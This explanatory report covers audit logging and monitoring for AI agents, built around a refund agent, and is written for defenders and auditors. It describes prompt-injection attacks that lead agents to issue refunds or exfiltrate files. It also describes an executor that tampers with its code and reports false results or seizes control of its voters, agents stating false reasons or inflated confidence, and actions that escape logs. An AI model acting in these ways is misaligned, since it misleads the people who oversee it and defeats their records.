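Balakrishnan and colleagues define two properties. Let *I*₁, ..., *I*ₙ be the approved intentions in order, *E*₀ the initial state of the outside world, and *E*ₖ its state after the executor has supposedly carried out the first *k* intentions. The log and the world are **consistent** if, for every *k* up to *n*, *E*ₖ is the state that results from faithfully carrying out *I*₁ to *I*ₖ from *E*₀. The log is **safe** if faithful execution would satisfy a set of rules *S* at every step. For the refund agent, *S* might include "no order receives more in refunds than the customer paid".

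Real voters make mistakes, so they enforce only an approximation of *S*. The paper describes three things that can happen when they approve an action they should have stopped:

- The executor does damage in the outside world. The company may have paid a bad refund, but the log still describes it accurately.
- The executor changes its own code and then reports false results. The log no longer matches the world, although its list of approved intentions is still correct.
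- The executor takes control of the voters or the decider, and every later action gets approval.

Isolation is meant to prevent the last of these. False results are a harder problem for an investigator because the entries look normal. The company would have to compare the entries with a source the executor doesn't control, such as the payment provider's transaction log.

The definition of consistency assumes that nobody else changes the outside world, which is rarely true. Balakrishnan and colleagues offer a looser version, which requires only that each action be faithful to its intention given the state of the world just before it runs. This limits what voters can check. A voter might see that nobody has refunded order 4471 and approve the payment, and an employee might refund it by hand a second later. The voter should instead check that the proposed action includes a condition, such as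 "refund this order only if it has no refund yet", which the payment system tests when it pays.

### Recovering without paying twice

LogAct is designed for at-most-once execution, meaning that an action runs once or not at all, so the executor doesn't repeat its last action after a crash. For refunds, a missing payment is better than a duplicate because the customer is more likely to report it.

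When the executor restarts, it writes a special result entry. The driver passes this entry to the model, which proposes ways to find out what happened, and those proposals go through the voters like any others. In the refund case, the agent could check whether the payment provider has a payment with the ID `int-7f20`. If so, the agent records the outcome; otherwise, it can propose the refund again.

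This procedure has two weak points. An executor that seems to have crashed may only have lost its network connection and could still finish the payment later, so the company has to cut off the old executor's access, or the provider has to ignore a second request with the same ID. The model can also misread the evidence, and Balakrishnan and colleagues concede that they can't guarantee a clean recovery.

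The driver is harder to restart than the other components. Two deciders can run at once because both reach the same decision and the executor ignores duplicates, but two drivers would each propose their own refund. A new driver therefore writes an entry that puts it in charge, and the other components ignore anything the old driver writes after that. If the new driver's entry is at position 9 in the log and the old driver writes an intention at position 10, no component should act on it. Anyone reading the log later has to apply the same rule, or they could mistake the entry at position 10 for a valid proposal.

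The paper's recovery test used a job that computes a checksum, a short fingerprint, for each of about 2,000 folders. The researchers stopped an unusually slow agent after 1,184 folders and gave its log to a second agent. In about half a minute, the second agent worked out that 816 folders remained and why the first agent had been slow. It then finished the remaining folders in 0.36 seconds. The speed came from better code, but the log let the second agent continue without repeating work. The test was forgiving because an output file showed which folders were complete and repeating a checksum does no harm, unlike repeating a $180 refund.

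### The cost of logging and voting

Logging itself added little overhead in a 30-second task where an agent wrote, compiled and ran a small program. The log grew to about 80 KB, of which 70 KB was the system prompt, the standing instructions sent to the model. The agent spent most of its time waiting for the model, even when the log was in a distant database. These figures suggest that a single agent can easily keep intent records, but they don't show how much storage a whole fleet would need.

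Voting costs more. The researchers tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office-style tasks while some of the data it reads contains hidden instructions from an attacker. They used an older model from 2024 and compared it with a newer one:

| Setup | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, no voters | 48.2% | 81.4% | 6.7 s |
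| Older model, rule-based voter | 1.4% | 49.5% | 10.6 s |
| Older model, rule-based voter and model-based voter | 1.4% | 78.4% | 12.2 s |
| Newer model, no voters | 0% | 91.8% | 13.3 s |

The rule-based voter stopped nearly all the attacks but also blocked a lot of useful work. Adding a second voter, which used a language model, recovered most of that work. The second voter read the user's request and the agent's history, and could then approve an action that the rules had rejected. With both voters, the agent used 13% more tokens (the units of text that a model processes) than with neither.

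The drop from 48.2% to 1.4% probably overstates how well the rules would work elsewhere. A language model wrote them based on the older model's runs on the benchmark, so they were in effect fitted to the test. The attacks that still succeeded involved only a reply and no action in the outside world, so there was no intention for a voter to block. The newer model did better than the older one with voters on both measures, though it may have encountered the benchmark during training.

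The researchers also didn't test full separation of the components in these runs. They isolated the voters and the decider from the executor but ran the driver alongside it, so a compromised executor might have been able to write intentions as if it were the driver. Only LogClaw, the version they built from scratch, lets the driver and the executor run separately.

These results concern blocking, but a company can use the log without any voters and still have a durable record of each proposed action before it runs.

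### Aegis, a gate in front of existing tools

Few companies will rebuild their agents around a shared log. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a gate that is easier to add and checks each tool call before it runs. (It is unrelated to the AEGIS monitor for scientific computing clusters.) A developer adds two lines of code that modify the library the agent uses to communicate with its model. When the model's response contains a tool call, the library pauses the agent and sends the call to a separate gateway.

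The gateway extracts all text from the call's arguments, including text nested up to 32 levels deep, and compares it with 22 patterns for database attacks, sensitive file names, leaked personal data and the like. It then checks the call against the company's policies. The result is "allow", "block" or "pending", and a pending call waits up to five minutes for a person to decide.

Over 1,000 consecutive calls on a local installation, the gate added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A model usually takes between one and thirty seconds to respond, so nobody would notice the delay. But the figure may not include all the time needed to make a durable record. Yuan and colleagues say it covers extracting the call, the trip to the gateway and back, classification and policy checks, but they don't mention storing or signing the record. Nian and colleagues,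 who include two of the three Aegis developers, therefore claim slightly more than this description supports when they present 8.3 milliseconds as the overhead of both checking calls and producing tamper-evident records.

It is also unclear whether Aegis creates intent records. It decides whether to allow a call before the call runs, but Yuan and colleagues don't say that it stores an allowed call before releasing it. Nian and colleagues list the tool's output among the recorded fields, so Aegis must write at least that part afterwards. If the gateway crashed while an allowed refund was running, the log might have no entry for it. A company considering Aegis should test this.

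Attribution is the weaker part of the design. In the paper's sample requests, the agent's ID is an ordinary field in the request body, and one sample omits it. The paper doesn't describe how the gateway checks the ID. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that Aegis records the component that made the call but only part of the delegation chain behind it. Aegis also can't detect calls that bypass the modified library, so an agent that can run its own code could contact the payments server directly.

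### What a perfect score on 48 attacks shows

Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in its developers' test and wrongly stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. All six were database queries containing "OR", which also appears in a common type of attack.

With only 48 attacks, a perfect score would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 7%, even if the attacks were a random sample of all possible attacks. But Yuan and colleagues chose them from documented techniques, and the gate looks for documented patterns. The developers acknowledge that it may miss new variants.

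Tests of two similar gates show how developers can reach a score of 100%. In *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), a gate for coding agents stopped 124 of 132 attacks after its developers removed shortcuts tied to the test cases, and all 132 after they added five rules. It blocked none of the 120 harmless calls in either round. In *Parallax* (2026), the gate's default setting stopped 277 of 280 attacks and no legitimate actions, while its strictest setting stopped every attack but also 36% of legitimate actions.

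Missed attacks matter less for an audit log than for prevention. If the gate records every call it allows, an investigator can still find a harmful refund that the gate misclassified as normal.

### Different meanings of "intent"

In LogAct, an intention is the exact action that the agent proposes to run. For order 4471, that means the tool, the order number and the amount. Others use the word for the agent's purpose. Sato (2026), in *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems*, a proposal submitted to the IETF, would have an agent declare its goal and its reasons before every action. A shortened declaration for the refund might be:

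```
{"requested_action": "Action::\"IssueRefund\"",
 "declared_goal": {
   "description": "Settle a complaint about damaged goods"},
 "reasoning_basis": {
   "type": "INFERENCE",
   "description": "Photo shows damage; policy allows a refund"},
 "confidence_level": 0.95,
 "hem_urgency": "NONE"}
```

The last field states whether the agent thinks a person should decide. An enforcement component signs the declaration and stores it in the log before checking whether the rules allow the action.

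Sato mainly argues that a record of actions shows what an agent did but not why. Without a declared reason, a company questioned by a regulator about the refund would have to reconstruct the agent's reasons from whatever other records it kept. Declared reasons could also make retries easier to understand. If the refund agent asks for $240, is refused, and then asks for $180, Sato's rules require it to refer to the earlier attempt and explain what has changed. The enforcement component keeps its own count of refusals, so an agent can't hide earlier attempts by leaving out the reference.

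In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), "intent" means a plan that the system draws up from the user's objective and the list of available tools before the agent reads any outside data. Ordinary code then compares each tool call with the plan. If the complaint about order 4471 contained a hidden instruction to change the customer's email address, the resulting call would probably not fit the plan. A call to issue a refund might fit it, even if a hidden instruction caused the call.

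For an audit log, the exact call is the most important of these, because a program can compare it with what happened. Sato's format has no required field for the arguments, so a valid declaration can omit both the order number and the $180. The enforcement component later checks whether the agent kept to its declaration, but it compares only the name of the action. If the agent paid $1,800 instead of $180, the log would still show a match.

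The proposal also lets simple agents use a reduced format that requires the action but no reasons. The enforcement component then fills in a confidence of 0.5 and a reason of "UNSPECIFIED". The first log entry shows that the agent used the reduced format, but someone who later averages the confidence scores might mistake 0.5 for the agent's own estimate, so leaving the confidence blank would be safer.

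### Whether early logging prevents invented reasons

According to Sato, storing the declaration first makes it "structurally impossible" to fabricate intent after the fact. This is partly right, because if a trustworthy component signed the text at 14:01, nobody can write a new explanation at 16:00 and pass it off as the original. But the agent can still write a false reason at 14:01.

In Sato's sequence, the agent reasons, plans, and then sends its declaration in the same request as the action. It therefore writes the explanation before the payment runs but after it has chosen the refund. A language model can give a sensible justification for a choice it made for other reasons.

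Suppose again that the customer's complaint contains a hidden instruction to approve a refund. The refund agent follows it and declares, with a confidence of 0.95, that the photo shows damage. The enforcement component signs the declaration, the agent issues the refund, and the check finds that the two match. The log's account of why the company paid $180 is then false, although it was properly signed and recorded on time. Sato acknowledges that the declaration "does not verify" the agent's intent and that a compromised agent may misstate its reasoning. This seems to conflict with the claim elsewhere in the proposal that nobody can rebut a committed intent, since an investigator could rebut the refund agent's reason by opening the photo.

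Access rules based on the declarations could make agents less honest in what they declare. One of Sato's sample rules allows a payment only if the agent says it is following an instruction, and another allows an agent to close a booking only if its confidence is at least 0.8. An agent that is refused at 0.7 and allowed at 0.8 has a reason to write 0.8 next time, whatever its real chance of being right. The newer version of the proposal lists inflated confidence as a security risk.

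The guarantee about timing depends on who holds the signing key. At the lowest of Sato's three levels, the enforcement component can be a library inside the agent's own program, with a key that the application manages. Anyone who controls that program could sign a declaration late and backdate it. The higher levels put the key in a separate process or in protected hardware.

A company can test an agent's stated reasons by checking the factual parts against other records, such as the photo and the order history. It can also rerun the case with and without a suspicious passage. If the agent approves the refund in 18 of 20 runs with the hidden instruction and in 2 of 20 without it, the instruction influenced the decision, even if no declaration mentions it. The company can also compare confidence scores with results. If the agent gives a confidence of 0.95 for each of 200 refunds, about 10 should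 turn out to be mistakes, and 60 mistakes would show that the scores are far too high. The newer version of the proposal includes a warning for this kind of mismatch.

The agent's stated reasons are still worth keeping, because even a false one can help an investigator decide what to check. They should go in a field marked as stated by the agent, next to the unverified client name. The log should take the tool and its arguments from the call that the payments server is about to carry out.

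### Stopping or continuing when the log fails

If the payments server can't store an intent record, it can either refuse the refund (fail closed) or pay it anyway (fail open). Sato requires failing closed, even at the lowest level. LogAct also fails closed, because its executor has nothing to act on if the log is down. Balakrishnan and colleagues assume a highly available log, which a small company may not have.

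Suppose the company pays 300 refunds an hour, each for $180, and the log is down for twenty minutes. If the server fails closed, 100 customers wait. If it fails open, the company pays out $18,000 without a proper record. An intruder who can bring down the log could halt refunds in the first case and take money unseen in the second.

For refunds, waiting is clearly better, since a customer can usually wait twenty minutes. It would be a bad rule for an agent that locks hijacked accounts, where the delay could do more harm than the missing record. The choice should therefore depend on the action:

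| Action | When the main log is unavailable |
|---|---|
| Look up an order | Continue, and keep a local record |
| Draft a reply for an employee to review | Continue, and keep a local record |
| Pay a refund | Hold the request until the log returns |
| Lock a hijacked account | Continue, keep a local record and alert a person |

A local record is a durable file on the same machine that the server later copies to the main log. It works well for short network failures, but anyone who destroys or takes over the machine can also destroy the file. The company should limit how long an agent may run this way.

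Failing closed doesn't help if the log breaks after the server has paid a refund, because the money has already gone. The server should keep trying to write the outcome and hold any further refunds until it succeeds. If a write times out, the log may have stored the entry even though its confirmation never arrived. The server should therefore retry with the same intent ID, so that a reader can recognise any second copy as a duplicate.

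### Leaving the logging call to each tool

A rule that actions must stop when logging fails works only if code enforces it. Microsoft's *Audit* documentation page describes an agent called entrabot, whose instructions require the model to log any security-sensitive operation first and not to proceed if logging fails. The logging function doesn't enforce this, so each place in the code that performs such an operation must itself call the function and stop if there is an error.

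A new tool can run without leaving a record if its developer forgets to add the logging call, or if the code catches an error from that call and carries on. Microsoft also gives the model its own tool for writing audit entries, with an instruction to use it before acting for the user. Those entries depend partly on the model following that instruction, and someone could hide an instruction in a document telling it not to.

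The function's defaults add to the problem. If it can't find the agent's ID, it writes "unknown" and lets the action proceed. If the caller doesn't specify an outcome, it writes "success". A developer who follows the advice to log first but leaves out that argument will record a success before anything has happened, and the log will be wrong if the action then fails or the program crashes.

Microsoft's own file-handling code avoids most of this with a shared wrapper that writes "pending" before each operation and "success" or "failure" afterwards. The wrapper replaced nine separate pieces of logging code, and Microsoft recommends the same pattern for new tools. A crash during an operation leaves a "pending" entry, which is much more useful than a false success. But developers still have to remember to use the wrapper.

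The payments server can enforce the rule more reliably because it alone holds the token for the payment provider. The company can put that token in a single function that contacts the provider only after receiving confirmation that the matching intent record is stored in the log. If a developer later adds another kind of refund, the new code has to call the same function to move money.

To test whether any tool can issue a refund without first recording the intended action, someone can make the log read-only on a test copy of the system and request a $1 refund through each tool that can issue one. If the provider's test account shows a payment, the tool that sent it can move money without leaving an intent record.

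## Matching intent records to outcomes and finding unrecorded actions

The intent record for order 4471 shows that the refund agent proposed to pay $180. Even with an approval next to it, the record shows at most that the payments server tried to pay. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, a page about the Agent Governance Toolkit, describes the same limit in the toolkit's audit log, which records what an agent attempted and whether the toolkit allowed it, but not whether the action succeeded. In Microsoft's example, an agent calls a web service that returns the success code 200 with out-of-date data. The log records "action allowed, executed", although the agent didn't get the data it needed.

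An action can also be recorded as "allowed" without having been checked against any policy. If a developer forgets to load any policy files, the toolkit allows every action by default, and its dashboard can still show the agent as "governed". A decision entry should therefore name the rule that allowed the refund, so that an investigator can tell whether the refund passed a check or was allowed by default.

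Even an outcome record can become wrong, because a refund may take days to finish. *The Refund object*, from the payment company Stripe's documentation, lists five statuses: pending, requires action, succeeded, failed and canceled. Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments* explains that a customer's bank may send the money back, for example because the account has closed, and that this can take up to 30 days. If the payments server writes "paid" at 14:02:11 and never checks again, the log may stay wrong. The server should add another outcome record when the status changes and keep the original.

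The log also needs a way to record that an outcome is unknown. Microsoft plans to add "succeeded", "failed" and "unknown" to the toolkit's entries. Sato's proposal for intent declarations has a summary entry with only three results: permitted, denied, or waiting for a person. "Permitted" requires an earlier entry showing that the action ran successfully, so none of the three fits a payment that the rules allowed but that ended in a dropped connection.

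### What each combination of records can mean

Comparing the audit log with the payment provider's list of refunds gives five possible results:

| What the records show | What it can mean | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|
| An intent and a matching outcome | The provider accepted the refund as proposed | Check later whether the refund failed |
| An intent and a denial | A rule or a supervisor stopped the refund | Confirm that the provider has no such refund, and look for repeated attempts |
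| An intent and no outcome | The server crashed, the request is still running, or the log lost the outcome | Ask the provider, and don't start a new refund until it answers |
| An outcome that differs from the intent | A bug, a request that something altered on the way, or a harmless cause such as currency conversion | Hold that component's refunds and compare the stored request with the provider's record |
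| A refund with no intent | An employee paid by hand, a tool bypassed the log, or someone stole the provider's credential | Find out which credential made the payment, and revoke it if nobody can explain the refund |

An intent without an outcome becomes suspicious only when the outcome is overdue. If the provider normally replies within two seconds, the company could raise an alert when an approved refund has had no outcome for a minute. The minute should start at the approval, since a supervisor may take an hour to answer.

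A denial followed by a payment is much more urgent. It means either that some route to the provider bypasses the payments server's decisions, or that someone paid the refund by hand after the server refused it.

### A crash after the payment request

Suppose that this time the payments server crashes while it is paying the refund:

| Time on the server's clock | Event | In the audit log? |
|---|---|---|
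| 14:01:52.000 | The server stores the intent `int-7f20` | Yes |
| 14:02:09.000 | The server stores the supervisor's approval | Yes |
| 14:02:09.120 | The server sends the payment request | No |
| 14:02:09.300 | The server process dies | No |

The audit log is the same whether the request never left the machine, the provider rejected it, or the provider paid the customer $180.

Only the provider's records can show whether the money moved. Another log entry on the server wouldn't settle it, because the server could crash after writing "sending now" but before sending the request, or after sending the request but before writing "sent".

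### Retrying without paying twice

The restarted server could simply send the request again, but if the provider had already paid, the customer might get another $180. An idempotency key prevents this. It is a unique value that the server attaches to the request and repeats on every retry, so that the provider can recognise a repeat. Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, a draft internet standard, describe a common form:

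```
POST /refunds HTTP/1.1
Host: api.provider.example
Idempotency-Key: "7f20c1de-93b4-4a6e-8d15-2be60f9a4c37"
Content-Type: application/json

{"order": "4471", "amount_usd": 180,
 "metadata": {"intent_id": "int-7f20"}}
```

If the provider has already paid the refund, it should return a result consistent with that refund and pay nothing more. If it is still working on the original request, the draft recommends error 409, and the server should wait. If the key arrives with a different amount, the draft recommends error 422.

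The server must save the key before the first attempt, and the intent record is a good place for it. If the server generates a new key after restarting, it loses the protection. The server should also resend the stored arguments instead of asking the model again, because the model might propose a different amount, such as $175. Jena and colleagues recommend long random keys, since an attacker who guesses another client's key may be able to read the stored response.

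Keys also expire. According to Stripe's *Advanced error handling*, the older version of its interface keeps them for at least 24 hours, and a retry after it deletes a key can start a new payment. The billing company Chargebee keeps them for only 30 minutes, according to its *Idempotent requests*. If the payments server crashes on Friday evening and restarts on Monday morning, an automatic retry could pay the customer twice. If the provider's limit has passed since the first attempt, the server should look up the refund instead of retrying.

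### Asking the provider what happened

A lookup is sometimes necessary even within the time limit. Stripe advises treating a 500 error as an unknown outcome, because the operation may still have taken effect. It stores that error under the key, so every retry returns the same 500. Stripe may later repair the operation without changing the stored error, so the server could keep getting an error for a refund that the customer has received.

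The server should put its own ID in the request, as in the `metadata` field above, so that it can later search the provider's refunds for `int-7f20`. The provider can also send the server a message, called a webhook, when a refund's status changes. The server has to verify the webhook's signature before using its contents, or anyone who could reach the server could report a false outcome.

If the lookup finds the refund, the server can complete the record:

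```
{"type": "outcome", "intent_id": "int-7f20",
 "time": "2026-12-01T14:09:30Z",
 "status": "paid", "provider_ref": "rf-90312",
 "source": "provider_lookup"}
```

The `source` field shows why the entry is seven minutes late. A lookup that finds nothing is weaker evidence, especially a few seconds after the crash, because the provider may still be processing the original request. Retrying with the key while it is still valid is safer than assuming that the refund failed. Once the key expires, Stripe recommends contacting its support team before repeating a payment whose outcome nobody can determine.

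### Matching records by ID instead of by time

Logs from other systems often lack a shared ID. tianpan.co's *The Audit Trail Mismatch* describes engineers who need six hours to find out whether a user authorised a transaction. The chat system, the agent, the tool and the outside service each use their own IDs, and the timestamps in the chat and agent logs differ by several hundred milliseconds, so the engineers match entries by user and approximate time.

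That method can fail when calls run in parallel. Suppose two copies of the refund agent each request a $180 refund within the same second, one for order 4471 with a supervisor's approval and one for order 4502 without. If the provider's list shows only times and amounts, an investigator could attach the approval to the wrong payment.

Clock differences can also reverse the apparent order of events. Suppose the payments server's clock is 400 milliseconds ahead of the provider's. The server sends the request at 14:02:09.120 on its own clock, and the provider pays 200 milliseconds later. The provider will record the payment at 14:02:08.920, so it will appear to have happened before the supervisor approved it at 14:02:09.000.

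tianpan.co recommends creating one transaction ID when the user makes the request and having every system record it. In the refund case, `case-88017` can do this. The company needs the intent ID as well, because a case may include two refunds, and each must match its own outcome. The payments server should generate the intent ID itself, since a caller could reuse an old one.

An ID can also establish the order of events. If the server creates a random approval ID only when the supervisor approves, and includes it in the payment request, the provider can't have received the request before the approval, whatever the timestamps show. Within the audit log, an entry's position is better evidence of order than its timestamp.

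### Comparing the log with records the agent doesn't write

Nobody can tell from the audit log alone whether it is complete. For refunds, the best record to compare it with is the provider's list, because it includes every payment from the company's account and no agent can edit it. The company should compare the two every day to find refunds that have no recorded intent, as well as intents that have no matching refund.

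If the company writes its audit log at a gateway, it can also compare that log with each tool server's log, provided the server records enough detail. Bishop Fox's *Otto Support* describes a deliberately vulnerable practice system that writes two logs of every tool call. The shorter one contains a time, a tool name, a session and a status. The longer one also shows the address the tool contacted, which in the example is an internal page holding an administrator's token. In the shorter log, that request looks the same as a visit to a public help page. MCP doesn't specify what a server must log, so the company has to check what each one records.

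Cloud providers keep logs too, but some are off by default. AuthZed's *Auditing and Logging MCP Server Activity for Compliance* reports that Google Cloud doesn't log data access through remote MCP servers unless the customer turns this on, because of the volume of logs. If the customer turns it on only after an incident, investigators won't have these logs for earlier access.

### Watching from the operating system

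If an agent deletes a file on the machine where it runs, no outside provider has a record of it, but the operating system can supply one. On Linux, the usual method is eBPF, which lets an administrator run small, checked programs inside the kernel (the core of the operating system) whenever, for example, a process starts or opens a file.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF to read an agent's messages to its model before encryption and to record what the agent's processes then do. It links the two by process ancestry, by matching file names or commands in the model's response, and by time, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds. In one test, a web page tricked a coding agent into sending a system file to an outside server during a software build. AgentSight recorded the whole sequence, from fetching the page to sending the file.

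This method can miss delayed actions. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that writes a harmful script and schedules it to run every hour. The system's scheduler starts the script long after the time window closes, in a process that doesn't descend from the agent. AgentLoupe therefore labels each file the agent writes and passes the label to any process that opens the file. It traced the scheduled script back to the original request, and also traced a harmful instruction that one session left in a file for another. These were only two case studies, and Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often the labels create false links or miss real ones.

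*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses similar labels for processes and files but doesn't read the model's messages. In the paper's test, an agent's script wrote a file that an unrelated program later read. Agent-Warden reconstructed the connection in all 120 runs, while the agent's own debugging trace ended before the second program. The labels can disappear after a reboot or when the machine runs short of memory, and the tool misses some ways of reading and writing files.

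Developers have measured very different costs:

| Tool | Method | Test | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | eBPF | Coding agent, three tasks | 0.4–4.9% |
| AgentSight, measured by Bao and colleagues | eBPF | Coding agent, three tasks | 1.7–4.5% |
| AgentLoupe | eBPF with labels | The same three tasks | 4.5–8.0% |
| Agent-Warden | eBPF with labels | Rapid file and process operations | 0.2–3.5% |
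| ExecWeave | Repeated snapshots | File and process operations | 62–409% |

A coding agent spends much of its time waiting for the model, so any monitor's overhead looks small relative to the total running time. Agent-Warden's overhead figures are more persuasive because its test had no such waiting.

The last row comes from *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026). Its portable collector takes snapshots of running processes at intervals, so it can also work on Windows and macOS, though Wong and Chen measured it only on Linux. It is slow and misses short events. It detected a process lasting about 16 milliseconds in 18 of 30 runs when it took a snapshot every 20 milliseconds, and in none when it took one every 500 milliseconds.

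Wong and Chen's tool links a command to a process only if exactly one observed process fits, and leaves the link blank if two fit. But if the collector misses the real process and records one similar process, the tool links the command to the wrong one, which can lead to a false accusation. Wong and Chen therefore mark every link made by this matching as inferred, and an audit log should do the same.

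For the refund, operating-system monitoring adds less evidence than the provider's list. It could show that some program other than the payments server contacted the provider, but usually not how much that program paid. It also doesn't capture what happens inside a remote MCP server, and an intruder who controls the kernel can defeat the monitoring.

### How actions escape the log

The simplest way for an action to go unrecorded by a network gateway is for the agent to use a tool on the same machine. Many MCP servers communicate with the agent through standard input and output instead of a network. AuthZed, which sells authorization software, notes that a gateway can't record these calls because they produce no network traffic. If a developer's agent reads the customer database through such a server, the gateway won't log the read. The company can add logging to the agent's harness or the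 tool itself, or allow access to the database only through a service that keeps its own log.

A permitted tool can also do more than its log entry shows. A call to "run script" may produce one entry while the script deletes a hundred files. Bishop Fox's practice system has a password-reset tool that writes temporary passwords to a separate text file without going through the logging code. The more complete of the system's two audit logs doesn't cover that file.

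Sometimes an action goes unrecorded because of a fault in the product that writes the log. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot could summarise a company file without the audit log showing that it had opened the file. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that a user only had to ask Copilot not to link to the file. heise online's *AI assistant* reports that such a request produced an empty log entry. This suggests that Microsoft built the entry from the links in Copilot's answer instead of from the file access, although neither account establishes the cause.

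Korman found the fault by accident while testing another product, so ordinary users may have triggered it too. Another researcher had reported it a year earlier. Microsoft told Korman that a full fix would arrive on 17 August 2025 and that it didn't plan to notify customers. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reported the fix on 22 August. If a file is missing from Copilot's audit records from before the fix, that is poor evidence that nobody used Copilot to read it.

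### Test 1: stop the process partway through

To test the crash case, someone can add pauses to a test copy of the payments server and kill the process at three points: after it stores the approval, after it sends the request, and after it receives the reply. The tester should kill it abruptly, with `kill -9` on Linux, because a normal shutdown gives the program time to finish writing.

After each restart, the provider's test account should show exactly one refund, and the log should contain one intent and a matching outcome. If there are two refunds, the server probably created a new idempotency key. If an intent stays open, no process is looking for unfinished refunds. The tester should also repeat the test with a 25-hour-old intent, to confirm that the server looks up the refund instead of retrying with an expired key.

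Testing whether intent records survive a power failure requires more than killing the process. The tester can cut the power to a virtual machine immediately after the log confirms an intent, then restart it and look for the record.

### Test 2: count actions that have no intent

For refunds, the company can import the provider's list into a database and run a query like this:

```
SELECT p.refund_id, p.amount_usd, p.created_at
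FROM provider_refunds AS p
LEFT JOIN audit_log AS a
  ON a.intent_id = p.intent_id AND a.type = 'intent'
WHERE a.intent_id IS NULL;
```

Suppose the provider lists 9,000 refunds for November and the query returns 60 that have no matching intent record. If employees paid 45 of those by hand, agents or intruders may have made the other 15. The log covers 8,940 of the 8,955 refunds that employees didn't pay by hand, or 99.8%, but the 15 still need an explanation. A second query should look for intent records that match more than one refund, since a program that bypasses the log could copy an old intent ID.

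When no independent list exists, the tester can perform known actions and look for them in the log. In *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026), Datadog Security Labs created an agent, changed its settings, shared it and published it, then waited 24 hours for the log entries. The log was missing four kinds of action that Microsoft had documented as logged, including removing an agent's login requirement and turning off the logging of its conversations.

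In October 2025, after Microsoft's fix, Datadog found all four in the log. By mid-November two of them no longer appeared reliably, so a company should repeat this test regularly and after every product update.

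## Protecting the record from later alteration

An entry logged in December can change or disappear before an investigator reads it in March. The refund agent might delete it because of a bug or a hidden instruction in a complaint. An intruder on the payments server might remove the traces of a theft. The company itself might want to change the record if a customer or the payment provider disputes the refund on order 4471.

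The company should keep the log where the agent can't write to it. The payments server writes the entries, and the refund agent has no credentials for the log's database. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft for a common log format submitted to the IETF, lets an agent write its own records at the lowest two of five trust levels and recommends a separate recorder, such as a gateway, at the higher levels. Sharif argues that a separate recorder has no incentive to omit or alter records. That is true of the gateway itself, but the company that runs it may have one.

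To protect the log from an intruder, the server should immediately copy each entry to another machine through an account that can add entries but not change or delete them. An intruder who takes over the payments server at 15:00 can then send false entries, but can't change or delete the copied entry from 14:02. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that likewise protects only entries written before an attacker takes over the machine.

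Neither measure prevents the company from altering the log, because its administrators control both machines. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes this point about any append-only log that stays within one trust domain. In a dispute, someone outside the company has to hold evidence of what the log used to contain, and a short hash is enough.

### A hash chain over three refunds

In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Any edit to an entry changes its hash, which then no longer matches the copy in the next entry. Here are three shortened refund entries, with invented four-character hashes in place of the usual 64 characters:

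```
1  {"order":"4471","amount_usd":180,"prev":null}     hash: 3fa1
2  {"order":"4480","amount_usd":95,"prev":"3fa1"}    hash: b27c
3  {"order":"4486","amount_usd":60,"prev":"b27c"}    hash: 90de
```

Suppose someone changes the first amount from $180 to $80. A verifier recomputes each hash and compares it with the value in the next entry:

```
Entry 1 now hashes to c845
Entry 2 contains 3fa1, expected c845    FAIL
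Entry 3 contains b27c, expected b27c    ok
```

The check fails at entry 2, although the change was in entry 1. Entry 2 is probably intact, because its hash still matches the value in entry 3.

Sharif's draft requires JSON to be ordered and formatted in a standard way before hashing because, as with the configuration hash, a difference in format would cause a false alarm.

The person who changed the amount can also repair the chain. They put `c845` into entry 2, compute the new hash of entry 2, and put that into entry 3. A program can do this for a million entries in seconds. Changing the last entry is even easier, because no later entry contains its hash. A chain by itself catches only careless editing. An auditor who wrote down the latest hash, `90de`, before the change can detect the repair, because the repaired chain ends in a different value.

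Hash chains, signatures and outside copies of the hash preserve a false identity just as they preserve a true one. If entry 1 contained a forged name, correcting it would break the chain, so the company would have to add a later entry that refers to entry 1 and records who really acted.

### Signing the entries

If the payments server signs each entry with a private key, an intruder who can write to the log's database but doesn't have the key can no longer hide a change by recomputing the hashes, because they can't produce valid signatures for the changed entries. Signatures also expose a change to the last entry, but they don't expose the removal of entries from the end of the log, because the remaining entries still have valid signatures and links.

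The company should keep the signing key away from both the log's database and the payments server's disk. Keeping it in a separate signing service prevents an intruder from copying it, though an intruder who controls the payments server can still get the service to sign false entries. The company can also limit the damage by replacing the key after every entry with a hash of that key and destroying the old one. Nobody can reverse the hash function, so an intruder who steals the key at 15:00 can't use it to forge an entry from 14:02.

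It is harder to protect the record from people who legitimately hold the signing key. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a system that signs and timestamps a record of a whole agent run and adds it to an append-only log. Seyedkazemi Ardebili concedes that whoever holds the key can sign a false record and no later check will detect it.

### Merkle trees and outside anchors

To check a hash chain, a verifier needs every entry. If one customer disputes order 4471, the company would have to hand over every other customer's refund as well. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one hash remains, called the root:

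```
                 root = H(h12, h34)
                /                  \
       h12 = H(h1, h2)       h34 = H(h3, h4)
          /      \              /      \
        h1        h2          h3        h4
```

To prove that entry 1 is in the log, the company supplies the entry, `h2` and `h34`. The customer computes `h1`, `h12` and the root, then compares that root with one they received earlier. If the company presents an altered entry or one that was never in the log, the roots won't match. If the customer didn't already have a root, the company could build a new tree that included the false entry. The proof takes seven hashes for a log of 100 entries and 20 for a log of a million.

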